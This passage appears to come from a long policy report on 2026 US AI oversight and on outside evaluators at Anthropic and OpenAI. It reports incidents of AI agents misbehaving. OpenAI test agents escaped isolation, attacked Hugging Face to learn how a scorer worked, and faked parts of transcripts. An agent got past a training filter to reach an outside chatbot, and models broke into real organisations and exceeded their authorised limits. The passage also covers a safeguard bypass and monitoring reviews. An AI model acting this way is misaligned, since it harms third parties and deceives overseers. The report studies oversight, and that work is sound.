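It had much less success keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House removed him after four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quoted an official as saying only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's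 science office in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the government gave no reason. NIST's director then took on the job too.

In May the centre expanded its testing agreements with developers, and Fall said that independent measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI. That month the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

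On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on testing advanced models. Developers could voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. Tests of the model's hacking ability would be classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. NIST, the centre's parent agency, would only be consulted.

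A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He particularly praised the centre's public reports of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he thought helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

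If the centre published the weaknesses of Chinese models but kept comparable results on American ones secret, it would be slanting the evidence. An imbalance could also arise innocently, because anyone can download and test DeepSeek's open models, whereas an American developer may provide an unreleased model only on condition that the results stay confidential. To tell whether politics played a part, an outsider would need a list of all the centre's tests, including unpublished ones.

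### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the day of the Journal's report, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every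 frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

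Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

Officials blamed Anthropic's response. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several of the outlet's sources said the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of the June executive order.

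The public knew of the order only through Anthropic's account and leaks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified a 2018 export law as its most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

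It was also hard to reconcile with the executive order signed ten days earlier, which stated that nothing in its section on releasing frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. The government had acted against both its own declared policy and the company's interests. If independent experts had persuaded it to do so, this would be one of the strongest cases of their shaping AI policy against the interests of firms and governments.

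### What advice came before the order

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, faced questions about this in Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of distributing the model. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said that there had been no review by other departments and that the law did not require one.

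His answer implies that the centre's testers supplied the technical basis for the order. Transformer reported instead that the decision resulted from a struggle among Bessent, Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. In its account, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but neither appears to have had much influence.

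The timing fits Transformer's account better. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so anyone evaluating Amazon's technique in response to the call had about a day. Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials until the following Monday. Officials could have learned what the model was capable of from the centre's earlier tests without learning how much this technique unlocked. The government could settle the matter by publishing the date and conclusions of the evaluation Kessler mentioned.

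Some officials may have wanted export controls before Amazon's discovery, and the discovery may have helped them succeed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

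The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of that dispute. Outsiders cannot test that suspicion without knowing whether officials examined competing models for the same weakness.

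Amazon's warning deserved some weight. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had a financial reason to keep quiet, which made the warning more credible than one from a rival. Amazon is still a company with its own commercial interests, not an independent expert body. Its researchers had found a specific flaw, but they had not shown that it justified withdrawing a model from every customer.

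Independent specialists who looked at the evidence were mostly unimpressed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had tried the technique on known vulnerabilities and on code in which they had planted flaws. CyberScoop reported that other experts also saw no proof that anyone had reached the dangerous abilities officials feared. None of them could know whether the government held classified evidence of something worse.

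### What changed before the reversal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

The clearest technical change during those days was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it to stop the technique that Amazon had found, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which Anthropic accepted even though it still considered the original flaw minor. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce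 the attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards at this stage and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards Fable had when Lutnick ordered the restriction. Their opinion would support the reversal but also make the original order harder to justify.

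However, the public has only Anthropic's word for what the testers concluded. The company had an incentive to repeat praise and leave out reservations, and the centre was not publishing its own assessments. Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A ban on publication can leave the tested company as the main source for what the testers found. Readers cannot infer much from the centre's silence either, because it would not publish any result, good or bad.

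Politics also contributed to the reversal. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Customers wanted the models back, and several security experts warned that the ban would help China. Officials may have come to believe that the new classifier controlled the danger, or they may have used it as a respectable way to end a damaging dispute.

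Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to help with the tests. This could considerably reduce the company's information advantage over the government, but the promises are voluntary and the test results may stay secret.

Other developers also had reason to cooperate. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. After June, the American government could credibly threaten to block a release, but it did not have to consult its own testers first. Transformer found that the centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

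The Commerce Department never had to publish its reasons. A duty to respond, like the one that applied to the EPA over its particle limit, would have required Lutnick to say what his testers had found and explain any disagreement with them.

### Its position after October

Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after AI companies signed a White House accord on outside auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force's other leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none came from the Commerce Department. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the centre was soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super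 Intelligence (CAISSI).

The force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It answers to the president and Wiles. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, so a recommendation for strict controls would be unwelcome to the person who appointed the force's leaders.

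In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but pointed to Clayton's force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

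Some argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. That is plausible, since its findings seem to have had little influence in June, when others had better access to him. But those findings would be even harder to check if the staff reported privately to the White House and still could not publish.

The centre still does some public work. It worked on the October guidance with the NSA and another security agency, and on 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Good methods are useful to every evaluator, but they are much less likely than test results to embarrass a company or a minister.

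### Protecting a testing institute

Some members of Congress want to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise the centre's yearly funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends, and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

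OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. A developer may want competent testers, and it may also prefer a voluntary federal programme to laws in many states. Either way, a bigger budget would not by itself give the testers a right to publish or oblige anyone to listen to them.

Some other government bodies have further powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. It can buy the cars it tests, whereas an AI institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The European Commission's AI Office is closer to a regulator than either national institute, but its enforcement powers are too new to have much of a record.

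Lawmakers have also discussed moving the American centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Possible homes include the Departments of Energy, State and War (the Pentagon). Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and experience of national security work, so the testers might get better equipment and more classified information there, but they would probably find it harder to publish what they learned.

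## What outside evaluators found inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Outside evaluators have no legal power over AI companies and no classified intelligence to compare their results with. But in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let a few of them read agents' transcripts, confidential risk assessments and the test scores of unreleased models. METR carried out three investigations, two of them with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each time, the company had a large say in how much of the evidence became public.

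### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had planned to be at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They warned in their second report that the data were incomplete, and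 OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts when they returned on 15 and 16 August.

The extra visits let the investigators catch a mistake. Until the third one, they thought a term that recurred in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was an agent's name, and the agent that usually went by it had organised much of the others' work. If the investigators had left on schedule, they would have published the mistake, and nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

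Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, in which investigators answered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore learned a lot about the agents but much less about the people in charge of them, including whether anyone had noticed warning signs in June. Information about those people would probably matter more to a legislator deciding whether to regulate the company.

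The evidence was also hard to analyze. The investigators had roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all in the six days, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

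OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The authors paraphrased some of the others, but readers can't check these paraphrases against the original passages, whose meaning was sometimes unclear even to the authors. The authors could still state at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

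Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had felt a pressure similar to the one the formal models predict for evaluators who depend on access. They knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive claims, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes 700 of the company's agents attacking another company. The pressure is more likely to have affected what they chose to stress, which readers cannot measure.

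*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August. The two accounts do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators relied on data from OpenAI. The investigators had not seen the company's report before publication or checked its claims.

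METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In more thorough studies, investigators would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The Hugging Face investigators could not trace the behaviour back to training because OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents from the inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board would not have needed the company's agreement to examine them. However, OpenAI gave outsiders access during its own inquiry and kept adding data when they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues thought this set an excellent precedent.

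### A summary with undisclosed redactions

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary, but the evaluators could not disclose what the company had redacted from it. They found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed, but they have not verified the fixes.

Readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed the worst problem. In the disclosure models, a company that had cut little would want the evaluators to say so, so refusing to let them would be a bad sign. But OpenAI may have agreed to the terms before anyone knew what the review would find, in which case the silence is weak evidence about the result.

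METR had accepted similar gaps before. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could not block the final industry-wide report. But each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell anyone. METR also mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant. A company that disliked where the review was heading could therefore have withdrawn, and readers would have assumed it had never agreed to take part.

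### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The Anthropic investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. AI researchers call the extreme version of this process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. It includes:

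- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- records of training computing power and of improvements in efficiency;
- headcounts, and estimates of how much progress particular employees were responsible for;
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them;
- figures for code written and money spent on running AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews and refused a few requests for information. It also gave METR a lot of time with two researchers who METR thought knew more than anyone else there about measuring the speed-up.

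METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied heavily on an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' benchmark scores. METR estimated that those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

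Even that range depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR could not say whether this was because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The access revealed evidence of acceleration that outsiders had missed. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 for the acceleration, and adding its newest internal models raised that to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. He thought someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. He also wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

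Employees gave much higher figures. Those using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR based this figure on informal polls and interviews, and it had warned in May that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. But a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI speeds up 12-fold the work that takes 55% of research time, but does not shorten the other 45%, which is spent waiting for experiments, the whole process runs about twice as fast.

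METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months.

Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal to governments because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR was not confident in it. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A second team might well have reached a different answer, but only Anthropic can give it the evidence.

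METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a big improvement on the OpenAI monitoring summary, because critics at least know which parts of the argument are missing. But some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes those words, and *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported the claim in similar terms when the report came out.

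According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research by a factor of 2, producing two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A statement that the factor was below 2 therefore implied that these measures were not yet due.

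Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2 and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2".

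The public sentence was not false, since a central estimate of 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic may sincerely have believed that the real figure was lower. But the measurements were far too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2, and even METR's own later estimate had an interval more than a point wide. The public sentence reduced "probably just under, plausibly over" to "not yet", which left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

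If the central estimate had been 2.03, with a note that the true figure might well be lower, it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have told the public it had passed a factor of 2 and left out the note. The August wording therefore looks like mild shading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

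Two points count in Anthropic's favour. First, the private version also included a reason to think the estimate was too high. That would have supported the public claim, so a company choosing its words purely for advantage might have published it. Second, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish a comparison that embarrassed the company. That doesn't fit well with a determined attempt to hide the discrepancy. Someone may have shortened a complicated paragraph for the public version without thinking hard about what the shorter one implied.

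It is unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain or lose by saying that its research had doubled in speed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, in what might be the largest such offering ever. The news might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators. But the statement appeared in a document about risk, next to a threshold that would bring extra duties, so its most likely readers were people looking for reasons to worry.

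Despite the understatement, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

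Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since then depends partly on how one counts. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is still under 2. With 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. A company could therefore accept all of METR's central figures and still deny crossing the threshold. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not describing her own investigation this time, thought the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

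Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised new measures to strengthen safety and security, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. If Anthropic says the threshold has been crossed, after denying this in August, METR will have a good claim to have influenced the decision, though four more months of faster research could also explain the change.

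An earlier review may already have influenced Anthropic. In May, METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research on its contents page. The timing fits a response to METR's criticism, but Anthropic's models were improving quickly over the same months, and the company may have seen the need for a change itself.

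METR had much less access when it reviewed another section of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against their operators' wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. By contrast, the evaluators in the high-access investigation had better terms but lost most of their best evidence. Reviewers who see only a company's own argument rarely learn anything the company would need to remove, so a lack of redactions may just reflect a lack of access.

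### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

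The safety argument for the cuts is serious. If a particular way of using AI agents doubles the pace of research, publishing it could easily do more harm than leaving a report poorly documented. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to make the same cuts, and even Anthropic might not always know which reason led to a particular cut.

Both reasons also weigh against publishing the evidence, but not much against showing it to someone who can keep it confidential. A second evaluator or a government testing centre could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to rivals. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would make access compulsory instead of leaving it to the company. The public would still have to rely on other people's judgement, but Anthropic would not have chosen those people.

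It is unclear whether METR's findings went against Anthropic's interests. In September, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa notes that the first concern Amodei gave was AI's growing role in building AI. METR's result contradicted Anthropic's August report but supported Amodei, and an independent body's finding that progress is alarmingly fast can help a company that is asking for an industry-wide slowdown.

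### Who stopped the training runs

AI companies paused or cancelled a lot of work in these months, which is unusual for firms racing each other. If outside evaluators had strong influence, some of their reports would probably have contributed to those decisions.

- In early August OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The company had said that it could not rule out Astra's having reached its "critical" level of capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
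- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.
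- Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.
- Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September.
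- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it had paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to that agent, while the Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.
- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

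The companies made all of these decisions themselves. Their own tests or the incidents revealed most of the problems, and none of these accounts credits an evaluator's report. The clearest outside contribution came from Hugging Face, which was the victim of the attack and had strong reason to make it public. It had no access agreement with OpenAI that could have prevented it from doing so.

The August pause is the most likely case of hidden influence by evaluators. By 15 August OpenAI had received two private reports from Wijk and colleagues, and it announced the pause three days later. Those reports may have persuaded someone senior that the agents' behaviour was worse than it had looked. However, OpenAI had kept its plans for preventing a repeat outside the inquiry, and it already had strong reasons to pause and investigate because its agents had just attacked a well-known business. Settling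 the question would require knowing when OpenAI's managers decided on the pause and whether they had read either report by then.

Companies can also slant their accounts of an incident after acting on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, rather than evidence that the models had misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that description. A faulty test setup explains how the models reached real organisations, but an investigator would also want to know why they carried on once there, which requires reading the transcripts.

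## Appointment, pay and publication rights of outsiders at AI companies

Outside evaluators can read an AI agent's transcripts and tell the public what they contain only on terms the company has accepted. Those terms changed quickly in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Companies had previously appointed outsiders to boards, with little visible effect on what the companies released.

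### Boards that companies appoint

Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year and could give advice but not stop a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. The employees' protest led Google to dissolve the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

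OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more formal power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can hold back a release until OpenAI deals with a safety problem. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. If it has, outsiders would have noticed only a later launch date, and OpenAI could have given any reason for the delay.

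In October 2025 OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members study subjects such as mental health and child development. The company said it remained responsible for its decisions. On the same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan in January and that OpenAI had intended to go ahead anyway. By the end of March OpenAI had reportedly shelved it. Because Altman had publicly backed the plan, this looks more like influence against a company's interests than anything known about the other boards. But staff and investors reportedly objected too, and the company had struggled to tell adults from minors, so the council may have made little difference.

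The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, a number designed to grow into a majority. They cannot halt a release themselves, but directors they elected could dismiss a chief executive who insisted on a reckless one. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the trustees or their directors blocking a release.

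### What the companies promised evaluators

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

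That phrase left much unspecified. An employee can usually message any colleague and read the company's internal chat, but also has to keep its secrets and can be fired. Evaluators wanted to see what employees see without taking on their obligations. In a public letter that month, they set out their minimum conditions, including control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

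OpenAI published its own list of seven principles on 22 September. One was that a company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers commonly give companies this time because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The argument is weaker for findings about how a company behaves. Learning that managers ignored a warning doesn't help anyone break into a system, and a delay lets the company announce its remedy before the public hears of the problem.

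The companies took a harder line in private talks than in their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. An existing contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, such a clause gives it something close to a veto over publication.

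Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators new to its models. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether the company had made major redactions.

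By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of the people. Reuters had not yet published its story, so publication cannot explain the change, though its reporters may already have been asking questions. The evaluators' letter had been public for at least a week, and Amodei would have found it awkward to go back on what he had said. The public accounts don't show which of these mattered.

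### Trade secrets and rivals

The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry valuable information to competitors. The same facts can be commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk. For example, a rival might use a description of how a company trained its model to work for longer without supervision to copy the method, while an evaluator might use it to understand why the model ignores instructions to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI were also approaching share sales that might value them at more than a trillion dollars each, so losing their secrets would have been unusually expensive.

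Evaluators can leak information accidentally. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A company could reasonably ask an evaluator to improve its security before it receives training records, and insist that it read them only on the company's machines.

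Two other safeguards under discussion would have damaged the evaluators' work. One was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. Staff would be less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator if a colleague were listening. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator with access to both would be well placed to see whether one company's tests are easier than the other's.

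### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
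- Evaluators on the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- METR is alone on the third tier. It has similar publication rights to the second tier, but its access is close to an employee's.

METR's six staff can use internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

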